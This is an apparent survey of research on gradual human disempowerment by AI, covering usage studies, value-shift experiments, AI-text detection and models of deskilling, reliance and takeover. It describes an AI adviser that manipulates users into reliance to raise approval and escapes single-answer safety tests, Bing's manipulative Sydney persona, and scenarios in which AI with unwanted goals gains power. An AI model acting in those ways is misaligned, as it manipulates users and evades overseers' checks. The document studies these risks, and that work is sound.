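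Over the year, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 percent. People were talking to Claude more about risky subjects such as relationships, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started to leave ratings. Troubling conversations could also make up a larger share of ratings without becoming more common overall, because users have fewer simple mistakes to report as models improve. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025, but the rise took several months, which suggests the new models don't fully explain it.

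### From private conversations to society

Sharma and colleagues connect these conversations to the 2025 scenario. They expect people to face competition from teams of humans and AI before facing it from AI alone. If such teams do cheaper or better work that fits human values less well, they will still win business from people who work unaided. A growing share of the work that shapes the economy and culture would then move away from what people value.

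The study measured how often a conversation could distort someone's judgment, which is part of one step. It assumed that the distortion carries over into finished work and pushes many people's work in a similar direction, and that the affected teams still win.

The measurements it did make give the link limited support, because the rates were lowest where most of the competition would occur. Software development came up in about 40 percent of conversations but showed almost no potential for distortion, partly because the screening step discarded purely technical conversations as irrelevant. The rate of potential distortion was about 1 percent in business and finance, compared with about 8 percent in relationships and lifestyle. Legal and government matters, at about 3 percent, look like a better place to look for effects on institutions.

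The direction of AI's influence matters because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If AI makes one lawyer too cautious and another too bold, the legal profession as a whole may hardly change. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) looked for a shift in the same direction across people's values. The researchers asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas and to complete a standard questionnaire about their values after each. Some participants discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the others read a fixed set of considerations written by AI. The chatbots had been instructed to help people think without recommending anything.

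Discussing dilemmas with any of the three chatbots led participants to give more weight to personal interests such as success, and less to their obligations to others, than the readers did. The differences ranged from 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, they had almost disappeared.

That is reassuring only if people make their next decision without AI. Someone who consults a chatbot about every important choice would be under its influence each time. Participants' opinions of the chatbots did not predict whose values moved, so asking people whether they trust AI would not reveal the effect. But a change in priorities is not always a distortion, since a conversation might help someone notice interests she had neglected.

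One experiment could test whether working with AI leads people to serve their own aims less well, and whether competition rewards the resulting work anyway. Researchers could ask city planners to write down what matters most in a project, then randomly assign some of them to work with AI. Clients would choose among the finished plans without knowing which planners had used AI. If clients preferred the AI-assisted plans even though those plans served the planners' stated aims less well, the result would support the proposed link between individual judgment and cultural change. If the AI-assisted plans served those aims equally well, the link would fail regardless of which plans clients preferred.

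### Later studies and benchmarks

Sharma and colleagues published their prompts so that others could repeat the study on other chatbots, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have done so. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups run their own studies of its usage data. According to Anthropic (2026), the company could review their papers for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse Claude, but it could not block unwelcome findings.

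One of those groups, at Stanford University, extended the work without replicating it. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 249,834 Claude conversations to see who was in control. People led in 72 percent of them, and the AI did most of the work alone in 18 percent. More than half of the tasks that could be assessed were consequential, meaning that they affected outsiders, were hard to undo or had serious costs. Users accepted Claude's output unchanged in 21 percent of trivial tasks but 13 percent of high-stakes ones. These findings are evidence that users don't simply obey Claude.

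A person can control a conversation with an AI and still judge poorly. Shao and colleagues found that the AI took the lead in 59 percent of conversations about making slide decks but only 5 percent of those about personal medical guidance. Yet health was among the riskiest subjects in the earlier study. A woman with a mistaken belief about her illness can ask every question, reject half the answers and finish more convinced than when she began. An indicator of control would rate her conversation as safe and flag the one about slide decks, so researchers need to measure distortion as well as control.

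The labels in the Stanford study are also uncertain, despite its large sample. For each question, the team compared its own labels for ten public conversations with the AI's. The labels matched 56 percent of the time at first, and the team revised the AI's instructions until they matched every time. Instructions tuned on ten conversations may work much less well on others. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the outside groups' questions worked well on public conversations but produced misleading categories on Claude's data, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the original conversations.

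In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested AI models instead of studying their users. They used AI to write 3,000 messages, 500 for each of six behaviors that they think support human agency. In one set, a user asks the AI to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer. A model scores well if it hands the decision back. Another set tests whether the model respects a user's odd values, such as a strong preference for palindromes, or steers the user toward money.

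Average scores across 25 models ranged from 24 percent for asking clarifying questions to 42 percent for respecting odd values. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on respecting odd values, at 25 percent, which a single total for each company would hide.

People do not agree much about what supports agency. When Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to rate a sample of the responses, each person's ratings agreed only weakly with the average of the others, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI model that scored the benchmark came closer to the human average, at 0.58. Its scores may be a fair summary of average opinion, but that average does not represent a consensus.

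The benchmark makes it more plausible that changes in Claude contributed to the rise in 2025, at least where attachment is concerned. Every model received the same messages, so a change in scores cannot come from a change in users. In one set of messages, the user asks the AI to become a close companion or professional adviser. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 percent for keeping their distance, and the Claude 4 models that followed scored between 12 and 24 percent. However, the messages were artificial and each exchange lasted one turn, whereas the worst conversations in Sharma and colleagues' data often lasted dozens of turns.

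Evidence from workplaces is thinner. In a 2026 survey of 299 employees at British organizations that had formally adopted AI, most said they felt confident in its output after a brief check. Daily users reported the most deference to AI and the most difficulty working without it. The study interprets this pattern as cognitive dependency and as a possible small-scale sign of gradual disempowerment. But the survey took place at one point in time, and people who already found their tasks difficult may have been more likely to use AI every day. A brief check could also be either careless or all that a simple task needs.

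Henley Business School's *AI attitudes*, a larger survey of 2,900 full-time British workers, found that 42 percent worried about depending on AI tools. Worrying about dependency does not mean that someone is dependent, and people who worry may take more care to stay independent. Only tests of what people can do without AI, such as studies of lost skills, could settle whether dependency is growing.

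### How much published text AI writes

Researchers have better data on how much text AI adds to culture than on how that text affects people. About 10 percent of webpages in a July 2026 sample showed signs of AI authorship, according to Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026). Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35 percent. But only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, and Pew cautions that these are not a random selection.

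*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal et al., 2026) used the Pangram detector on websites from the Internet Archive and classified about 35 percent of those newly published by mid-2025 as written or assisted by AI. The marketing firm Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 English-language articles and lists. It estimated that the share of mainly AI-written articles was 48 percent two years after ChatGPT's release and has stayed around half since, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The estimates of a tenth, a third and a half are compatible because they cover all pages, newly published websites and recent articles, respectively.

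Detectors make mistakes, and the effect depends on how common AI text is. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two detectors on English pages from 2019 to 2021, before capable language models existed, so every page they flagged was an error. One of them, an open version of Pangram, flagged 4.5 percent of about 1.3 million pages. The other, Binoculars, flagged 3.0 percent. If a detector catches all AI text and wrongly flags a share f of human text, the true share of AI text is:

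true share = (flagged share − f) / (1 − f)

If Pew's method had the same error rates, which it may not, its 10 percent estimate would fall to between 6 and 7 percent, while its 35 percent estimate for recent pages would fall only to between 32 and 33 percent. Running a second detector gives limited help, because AI text that is easy for one detector to identify tends to be easy for the other.

Text that a person and an AI wrote together is harder to detect. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT came out. Both rarely mislabeled these essays as AI-written. Errors became much more common when the researchers also counted essays labeled "mixed," and for one detector they rose about tenfold once the researchers also accepted less confident labels. Studies of influence most need accuracy on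 mixed text, because that is where a person's ideas and an AI's compete.

Detectors can also make more errors on some groups' writing than on others'. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven early detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the essays as AI-written. Newer detectors are much better overall, but anyone who compares countries should still check the error rate in each country. Otherwise, a country where many people write in a second language could appear to rely on AI for its culture more than it does.

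Even a perfect count of AI text would measure adoption, not influence. Researchers could get closer to measuring influence by weighting each text by its number of readers and recording who chose its subject and argument. In a step toward measuring effects, Dolezal and colleagues found that as AI text increased, websites became more similar in meaning and more positive in tone, but they did not find a significant fall in accuracy. Greater similarity could be an early sign that people are losing influence over culture, though search engines and advertisers gave websites reasons to resemble one another long before ChatGPT.

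### Companions and everyday speech

Companion use is harder to measure than text because the result depends on who is asked and what counts as a companion. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in 2025 and found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. Roughly a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. The teenagers reported their own use, and someone who chats with ChatGPT about her day may or may not think of it as a companion.

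Sharma and colleagues used conversation records instead and found severe attachment in only 1 in 1,200 conversations. The two results are compatible because one is a share of people and the other a share of conversations, and because Claude is not primarily a companion product. Among moderately or severely attached users, the AI most often served as a substitute therapist, and romantic partner was also a common role. To learn about influence, researchers would have to ask what the companion changed. For example, a teenager who rehearses a difficult conversation with an AI and then has it with her father has not lost a human relationship.

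Studies of how AI changes people's language often track particular words. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues compared the vocabulary of biomedical abstracts from 2024 with what trends in earlier years would predict. Words that chatbots use often, such as "delves," were so much more common than predicted that AI must have helped with at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts. This is a minimum because the method misses abstracts whose writers removed those words.

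Hiromu Yakura and colleagues then looked for the same effect in speech. They had ChatGPT edit human writing to find out which words it uses more than people do, and searched for those words in hundreds of thousands of academic talks and podcast episodes. Several became noticeably more common after ChatGPT's release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that AI had helped to write, though this is less likely in a conversational podcast. If people now say "delve" without AI's help, they will also write it that way, and the word will become a less reliable sign that AI wrote a text.

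A change of vocabulary is weak evidence of influence by itself, because people have always picked up words from books and television. The experiment on value priorities comes closer to showing influence, because participants' advice retained ideas as well as words from their own chats. But Rahman and colleagues did not find that participants' advice became more alike.

### Does culture change first?

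*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a machine learning workshop paper, argues that gradual disempowerment starts with culture. In memetic capture, AI gradually takes over the ways people create, select, pass on and argue about ideas, until culture no longer serves them and they can no longer tell. AI does this by producing cultural works, choosing what people see, and replacing people as conversation partners. Sahoo thinks that people notice when they cannot find work or their votes stop mattering, but not when their own wants change. These changed wants then lead to bad politics, which leads to weak regulation and then to more AI.

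The evidence is mostly argument and citations. The main case is Sydney, a volatile and manipulative persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Articles about Sydney became potential training data, and researchers later found they could prompt other companies' models into similar behavior. A pattern can evidently pass from one AI system to another through published text. But the case does not show that anyone's values changed. People also noticed Sydney immediately. It made headlines, and Microsoft restricted the chatbot within days.

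Sahoo's account of how AI takes over cultural production also weakens the claim that culture comes first. AI works displace human ones partly because they are cheaper, so the process would start with publishers and studios cutting costs. To test the order, a researcher could pick one kind of work, such as stock photography or romance novels, and date three changes: when AI works took a large share of sales, when human creators' incomes fell, and when audiences' tastes shifted. If incomes usually fell years before tastes shifted, culture would not be the starting point.

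Some evidence suggests that AI is replacing people as conversation partners. A survey in FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* found that 38 percent of respondents thought newer workers had fewer natural chances to build relationships because many routine interactions no longer happen. The survey does not show that AI directly weakens those relationships, but it does suggest that people can notice this kind of change while it is happening.

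The idea that cultural loss conceals itself is hard to test. People who complain about AI in culture have noticed a loss, but those who don't complain may be either content or captured, and their survey answers would be the same in both cases. One way around this is to compare language groups. AI became fluent in some languages years after it became fluent in English, so researchers could check whether tastes and values changed sooner among English speakers than among otherwise similar speakers of those languages.

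Sahoo proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index for each jurisdiction. It is a weighted average of four scores: how much widely seen work is made mainly by people, how much people, rather than algorithms, choose what circulates, how much people interact with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse AI's output is compared with human culture. Citizens' assemblies would set the weights. This respects local values, but two countries with identical cultures could receive different index values.

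A more serious flaw is that the proposed alarm could miss a slow decline. Regulators would have to investigate if any of the four scores fell by more than a set amount within 12 months. Suppose the limit is five percentage points and the score for human-made work falls by four points every year. After ten years it would be down 40 points without setting off the alarm. An indicator of gradual change also needs to measure from a fixed starting point, so that it captures the total of many small losses.

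### Mathematics as a worked case

Mathematics is a small culture with unusually good records, so it is a convenient example for working out what an indicator of influence should include. This illustration does not come from research on gradual disempowerment.

By November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* That figure measures adoption but doesn't distinguish between using AI to tidy an author's English and using it to supply the entire proof. It also depends on authors' honesty and on what they think they need to disclose.

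STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further by requiring every submission for its 2027 meeting to include a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee therefore asks for evidence of understanding, much as planted errors test whether a reviewer is really checking. It does not restrict the use of AI by authors or reviewers.

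A video is weaker evidence than a live conversation, because an author can rehearse a script that AI wrote. A conference could add a short interview for a random sample of papers. The interviewer might remove one of a theorem's assumptions and ask the author what would go wrong, or propose a variation and ask whether it is likely to hold. The share of authors who can answer, measured every year, would be a useful indicator of understanding.

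People can understand something without having influenced it, as when a historian explains a war they had no say in. Similarly, a mathematician might explain a proof clearly even though an AI chose the problem, found the argument and suggested where to publish it.

The three parts of situational disempowerment help sort what else to record. False beliefs are the smallest worry, because software can check a formal proof line by line even if nobody understands it. For actions, journals could ask who found the main idea, who decided the paper was finished, and whether the authors changed anything important in the AI's output.

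Judgments about which questions are worth asking matter most for influence over mathematics, because no proof checker can settle them. For each year, researchers could take the results that attracted the most later work and trace where each question came from: a person's conjecture, an AI's suggestion or a company's choice of a famous problem to show off its model. They would need the same record for the years before AI, because funders and fashion already strongly influenced what mathematicians worked on. If the share of questions that came from mathematicians fell well below that earlier level, mathematicians would be losing influence over their subject, even if every author could explain every proof.

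## Models of tipping points and irreversible dependence

Suppose the share of mathematicians who could explain their own proofs fell by two percentage points every year. That trend alone would not show whether they could recover by doing more of the work themselves or would soon pass a point after which they couldn't, because both kinds of decline can look the same until someone tries to reverse them.

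Kulveit and colleagues asked where such thresholds lie. RAND's terminal state describes a possible end point, but not how people would reach it. To study that, researchers need a model with explicit rules for how dependence grows and how people recover. Several models appeared in 2026. Their most alarming results come mainly from their assumptions, some of which researchers could test.

### Capability and delegation

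Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, follow two quantities that run from 0 to 1. H is people's capability at some kind of work, and D is the share of it they delegate to AI. The AI has a fixed capability K. If everyone delegates equally, the equations are:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

The first equation subtracts forgetting from learning. People learn only from the work they still do, which is 1 − D. They learn faster if they already know something (H + ε) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). α sets the overall speed of learning, and ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning again. In the last term, people forget at rate β, in proportion to how much they know and how much they delegate.

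In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse, and γ sets how strongly they respond. People also delegate because others do, and the last term represents this social pressure, with strength δ. The factors D and 1 − D make delegation start slowly and level off.

The equations form a feedback loop. When people delegate, they practice less, so their skill falls further behind the AI's, which gives them more reason to delegate. For any K below 1, the loop has two stable outcomes with a tipping point between them: people keep full capability and delegate nothing, or they delegate everything and lose all capability.

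With the paper's baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5) and K = 0.85, the tipping point is at about H = 0.94 and D = 0.09. With the same AI, a population that starts at H = 0.95 and D = 0.02 moves toward full capability, while one that starts at H = 0.8 and D = 0.1 moves toward total dependence.

Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people with some random variation, for 200 steps at each of 50 values of K. Average final capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 at K = 0.85 and 0.162 at K = 0.90. They therefore put the critical threshold at about 0.85. The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilize predator and prey populations.

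How good an AI has to be to cause a collapse depends on how skilled people are when it arrives, so the figure of 0.85 partly reflects the model's starting conditions. The simulated people start at about H = 0.8 and D = 0.1, which is already on the side of the tipping point that leads to collapse when K = 0.85. In the paper's supplement, a population that starts with more skill and almost no delegation reportedly stays near full capability at every K below 1. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model.

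The paper also estimates K for real systems by dividing an AI's scores on four professional benchmarks by those of human experts. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 two years later. By this measure, AI passed the threshold more than three years ago. But a step in the simulation does not correspond to any fixed length of real time, so we can't tell whether the predicted collapse is overdue.

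### What the deskilling studies measured

To estimate the forgetting rate, Park and colleagues assume that skill decays exponentially while people use AI:

β = −ln(1 − fraction of skill lost) / time

One of their sources is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI to highlight possible growths during the examination. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. That is a relative fall of 21 percent, so over 12 weeks:

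β = −ln(1 − 0.21) / 12 = 0.236 / 12 ≈ 0.020 per week

At that rate, a doctor would lose half her skill in about 35 weeks, but the estimate is very uncertain. The study's 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, which gives a β anywhere from 0.005 to 0.039. The later examinations were also spread over the three months, so on average doctors had used AI for closer to six weeks than twelve, which would roughly double the rate.

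The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. It also has no later measurements, so we can't tell whether the doctors kept getting worse, leveled off or recovered. A model with a threshold and a model of simple decay make different predictions about that later course.

The other sources fit the formula less well.

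- Students who had practiced with unrestricted GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower on an unaided exam than students who had not. They were still learning the material, so they may never have acquired the skill that the model has them forgetting.
- A study of drivers found a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and changes in spatial memory over three years. Park and colleagues treat this as a 30 percent decline, but a correlation does not indicate how large a decline was.
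- In a flight simulator, 38 percent of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness. The model counts this as a 38 percent loss of skill over a 20-year career, on the assumption that nearly all of them would once have passed.

Each fit uses one number to set one parameter, so the formula would have matched any result. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a broader test, which uses 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Their first equation fits the scores well when internet adoption stands in for delegation (D). But because they took D from the adoption data, they never used the second equation, without which the model has no loop and no tipping point. The fit is at most evidence about learning and forgetting, and they accept that it does not prove technology caused the declines.

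### Is the loss permanent?

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. In their supplement, they estimate that regaining half of full capability from zero takes about 2,000 steps, but a sensitivity test in the main paper gives a recovery time of 78 steps for the same ε. Solving the first equation with D = 0 gives about 92 steps. The 2,000-step estimate does not account for learning speeding up as people regain some skill.

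For comparison, people who delegate everything take about 154 steps to fall from full capability to 1 percent of it. In this model, people who stop using AI regain half their skill in less time than they took to lose nearly all of it, so the loss lasts only because they keep using AI. With the baseline values, delegation keeps growing unless people outperform the AI by a margin larger than D. People in the model don't cut back when they notice a loss, and no employer or regulator makes them. The model therefore leaves out the resistance that Jedlička found missing from the 2025 account.

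The model does allow for involuntary breaks from AI use. At K = 0.9, people with a perfectly reliable AI end at a capability of 0.127. If the AI fails in a quarter of the steps, they end at 0.346, because each failure makes them practice. This result assumes that people do the work themselves during an outage. If they stopped working until the AI was restored, the outages would not improve their capability.

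A model of government institutions builds permanence in more directly. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, argues that institutions that chase visible crises will hand more decisions to AI and lose the expertise to challenge it. Human decision-making capacity C changes each year as follows:

C(next year) = C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if people leave the capacity unused)

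The equation has no term that could increase capacity, C. In the model, institutions never hire, train or learn from mistakes, so any delegation eventually reduces their capacity to nothing. Sahoo varied the two rates and found that capacity always passed a point of no return, after 8 to 50 years. He took this as a sign that the result was robust, but the equation guarantees that outcome, and the rates only affect when it happens. The equation also cannot produce the recovery he reports under his strongest package of reforms.

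His historical check is also flawed, because its figures contradict each other. He reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and that its share of all federal spending fell from 86 to 52 percent. But the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion would have been about 6 percent of the total.

### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

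*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) derives a tipping point from individually sensible choices. In its model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case. People who study a problem gain both, but the general knowledge mostly benefits others. An AI that gives accurate advice on each case improves individual decisions but gives people less reason to study.

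General knowledge then shrinks, because the world changes and fewer people are updating what everyone knows. As it shrinks, people also gain less from studying their own case, since they have less to build on. In the worst outcome, general knowledge falls to zero and even excellent AI advice is useless. That last step depends on the assumption that knowledge of a particular case has no value without general knowledge.

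Acemoglu and colleagues, unlike Sahoo, prove when this trap exists and when it doesn't. They set the cost of effort e at eᵃ/a, where a > 1. When the stock of general knowledge X is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to the power 1/(2(a − 1)).

If the stock of knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter of what it was. When a = 1.5, people cut their effort only to half its previous level, which is more than enough, so knowledge grows again. When a = 1.2, they cut it to about 18 percent, and knowledge keeps shrinking. The trap exists only if a is below 1.25, which means that a 1 percent fall in the reward for learning makes people cut their effort by more than 4 percent.

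That would be a very strong response, since economists usually find that hours of work change by less than 1 percent for each 1 percent change in pay. Learning may respond more strongly, because people can skip it without losing this month's wages. The paper cites evidence that people now post less on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, because they ask AI instead. This supports the claim that AI reduces contributions to shared knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the response is strong enough to create a trap.

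If the trap exists, more accurate AI raises the amount of general knowledge a society needs to avoid it. A society just below the tipping point could therefore recover by temporarily suspending the AI, but one that had fallen much further could not. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes such a policy, in which a temporary moratorium is followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy.

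Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is identical and that generations do not overlap. She argues that adding a grandmother would change the main results about stability. The equations partly support her. If even a small group kept learning regardless of the reward, general knowledge could not vanish, because their effort would exceed the tiny amount needed to sustain it near zero. It could still settle far below today's level.

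### An adviser that gains from reliance

In the models so far, AI is a tool that people choose to use more or less. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* considers an AI whose own messages can make a person rely on it more. If r is the share of the person's behavior that follows the advice, then after each exchange:

r(next) = (1 − d) × r + g × (1 − r)

Here d is how fast reliance fades, and g is how strongly the latest message builds it. A flattering message might have a high g, while a plain answer might have a g of zero.

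The paper's index of disempowerment at time t compares two values, both judged by the person's original goals:

Disempowerment(t) = V(alone, at the start) − expected V(with advice, at time t)

The index is what the person could have achieved with no adviser minus what they can achieve from their present situation, given how much they now rely on the advice. It equals the harm from past advice, plus the control the person has given up over future choices, minus any benefit from good advice. The harm can remain after the person stops listening, as when an adviser has talked someone into selling her house. If the advice has helped more than it harmed, the index is negative.

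The main result is that an AI that learns to maximize approval gets more total approval by building reliance only if its relationship with the user lasts long enough. A message that builds reliance gets slightly less approval now but leads to more later because, by assumption, reliant users rate the same answers more highly.

In the paper's example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 points and closes 1 percent of the remaining gap to full reliance. Full reliance would add 1 point to every later rating. Each exchange counts for 5 percent less than the one before. If the AI's memory of the user resets after 15 exchanges, it never tries to build reliance, but if the reset comes after 16, it does. Without resets, it would send 64 of these messages in a row, until the user followed its advice about 47 percent of the time. A safety test of single answers at launch would miss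 this, because the same AI behaves differently once it has a longer memory.

This threshold applies to the length of the relationship, not to people's ability to recover. The example also sets d to zero, so reliance never fades unless something resets it. The model leaves out skill loss and changes in what people want. It also leaves out the most hopeful response to advice, in which a driver sees the recommended turn, guesses that there is traffic ahead and finds her own better route.

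### Simulated workers and simulated societies

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, used a simulation to test measures of dependence. They gave 1,000 simulated agents six skills each and a stream of random tasks. The agents first worked without AI, then with AI available, and finally with AI available on harder and less familiar tasks. Some always used AI, some never did, and some used it half the time. Agents learned almost 50 times as fast from a task they did alone as from one they did with AI, and repeated reliance on AI eroded their skills. They switched the AI off at intervals to see what the agents could still do.

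The researchers compared each group's performance with the better of two alternatives, the person alone or the AI alone. In one typical setting, agents who always used AI matched the AI, those who used it half the time did 2.8 percent worse, and those who never used it did 26.5 percent worse. No group beat the better alternative, even when the researchers set skill loss to zero. This follows from the design, because each task went to either the AI or the person, and a mixture of the two cannot beat the better one. The combination beat both alternatives only after the researchers added a term that let a person's skill improve the AI's output.

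The simulation also exposed a weakness in the "drift rate", which measures how fast people's unaided performance is changing. Di Santi and Florida treat a negative rate as the sign of harmful delegation. In the final period, the rate was very close to zero in all three groups, even for the agents who always used AI, because they had already lost nearly all their skill. Someone who started measuring at that point would conclude that their reliance on AI was sustainable.

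Di Santi and Florida see the simulation as a check on whether the measures can distinguish different situations. They say it does not estimate how fast real people lose skills or prove that real users delegate in this way, and that its results are not evidence about any human population. They say studies of people must supply the actual numbers.

Douglas proposed more ambitious simulations, of whole AI civilizations, and asked for software that would make them very easy to run. Three earlier experiments come close to parts of his proposal.

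- In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera put up to about 1,000 AI agents into the video game Minecraft. The agents took up different occupations and spread a joke religion from town to town. In one test, a few influential agents campaigned about a tax, and the others voted to change it and then changed how much they paid.
- Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) rewarded pairs of AI agents for picking the same name for something. Whole groups settled on one name without a leader. A committed minority could then overturn it, but only if the minority was large enough, and the size it needed depended on the AI model.
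- Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had agents play a game about giving, and let each new generation see the strategies of the most successful players in the last. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew more generous over the generations, while groups of GPT-4o agents did not.

The naming experiment found a real tipping point, but in the habits of AI agents rather than in human influence. None of the three included people who could lose power. Experiments in which personal AI agents share a resource come closer, but they mainly test whether aligning each agent is enough. To test gradual disempowerment, researchers could give human players a vote and some property in a society like *Project Sid*'s, add AI agents until the humans rarely get their way, and then remove those agents. The loss would be reversible in that society if the humans' share of decisions returned to its old level,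 but not if rules and alliances formed in the meantime kept them out.

### Telling a threshold from a steady decline

In the four models of dependence, the rate at which people lose skills is the only parameter that researchers have tried to estimate from studies of AI users. Those estimates are rough, and the lasting losses depend on other factors.

| Model | Assumption behind the lasting loss | What researchers could measure |
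|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | People never use AI less in order to protect a skill | Whether people who learn that their unaided performance has dropped choose to practice more |
| Sahoo | Institutions never rebuild lost capacity | How long agencies take to regain expertise after they bring outsourced work back in-house |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | People cut their learning effort very sharply when it pays less | How study time changes when an exam or qualification becomes less valuable |
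| *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* | Reliance raises approval and does not fade | How new and long-term users rate identical answers, and whether people still follow advice as readily after a break |

A model with a threshold also predicts, unlike a model of steady, reversible change, that people with different histories will end up with different levels of dependence under identical conditions. Researchers could test this without risk to patients by having doctors examine recorded colonoscopies. They would randomly assign the doctors to use AI for zero, three, six or twelve months, take it away for three months, and then let everyone choose how much to use it.

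If change is steady and reversible, the groups should gradually converge in how often they use the AI and how well they do without it. If there is a threshold, they should split. Doctors who had kept enough skill would keep practicing without the AI, while those who had lost too much would return to it and decline further. The period of free choice is essential because, in Park and colleagues' equations, even people with no skill recover while someone keeps the AI away from them.

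Researchers may also be able to detect a threshold before anyone crosses it. In ecosystems, recovery from small disturbances often slows as a tipping point approaches, and Park and colleagues suggest looking for the same slowdown in human skills. AI outages already provide such disturbances, so a hospital could record how long its doctors take to return to their usual unaided detection rate each time the system fails, and whether that time increases from year to year.

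## Whether aligned AI would make a separate field unnecessary

None of these models includes people asking the AI whether they have come to rely on it too much. A doctor with a capable, honest assistant could ask whether her skills were slipping, and it might tell her to do every fifth colonoscopy without it. Some critics of the 2025 paper think whole societies could do the same, with people asking an aligned and wise AI whether they are losing influence and what to do about it. They conclude that researchers should work on alignment and that gradual disempowerment needs no field of its own.

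Duvenaud has described gradual disempowerment as perhaps a subset or extension of alignment, though he thinks it may call for somewhat different skills.

### The case for just asking

Ryan Greenblatt, who had found the theory hard to make coherent, set out the argument in the online discussion of the paper. He expects people with aligned AI to ask it where a proposed way of running a company or government would lead, and to choose another way if the answer is that people would lose all control.

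Shareholders, board members and officials have the strongest reason to consult their AI advisers, because they want to keep their power. Greenblatt therefore doubts that they would hand an organization to an AI with a mission they could no longer change. If a few organizations did so anyway, everyone else would have advisers too and could stop them through the courts. He expects selfishness to be enough to motivate people to do all this.

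Greenblatt expects some people to keep most of the power. He thinks they could keep everyone else alive at little cost, but he says the typical person shouldn't find this reassuring.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) makes a similar argument. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding the power. If AI does all the work but people own it, the owners receive the income, and governments can tax it. He also asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose power if each had a truthful, superintelligent assistant, since there are few enough of them to make a deal with each other. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

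If Davidson and Greenblatt are right, total disempowerment is unlikely, but nearly everyone could still lose their influence to a small elite. Davidson acknowledges that this could happen without anyone seizing power, as market and cultural changes gradually reduce most people's influence. Researchers would still need to measure that process, with more attention to who keeps their influence.

### Copying the winner's strategy

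Greenblatt's argument draws on an idea from Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which is named after a proof technique for games. In the board game Hex, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could steal it. Christiano imagines that AI with unwanted goals controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the rest. If people have equally capable aligned AI, they can divide their resources into 99 equal parts and use each part as the other AI uses its own. By symmetry, people should expect to end up with about 99 percent.

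For gradual disempowerment, this means that if a fully automated company outgrows its rivals, the rivals can automate too and their owners can collect the profits.

David Krueger, a co-author of the 2025 paper, challenged this with a thought experiment about two competing teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. Krueger predicts that A will win and that its people will no longer be in power. Greenblatt replies that B's AI can compete exactly as A's does and consult its people only about what to do with the winnings, so B should win almost half the time if the teams start out equal.

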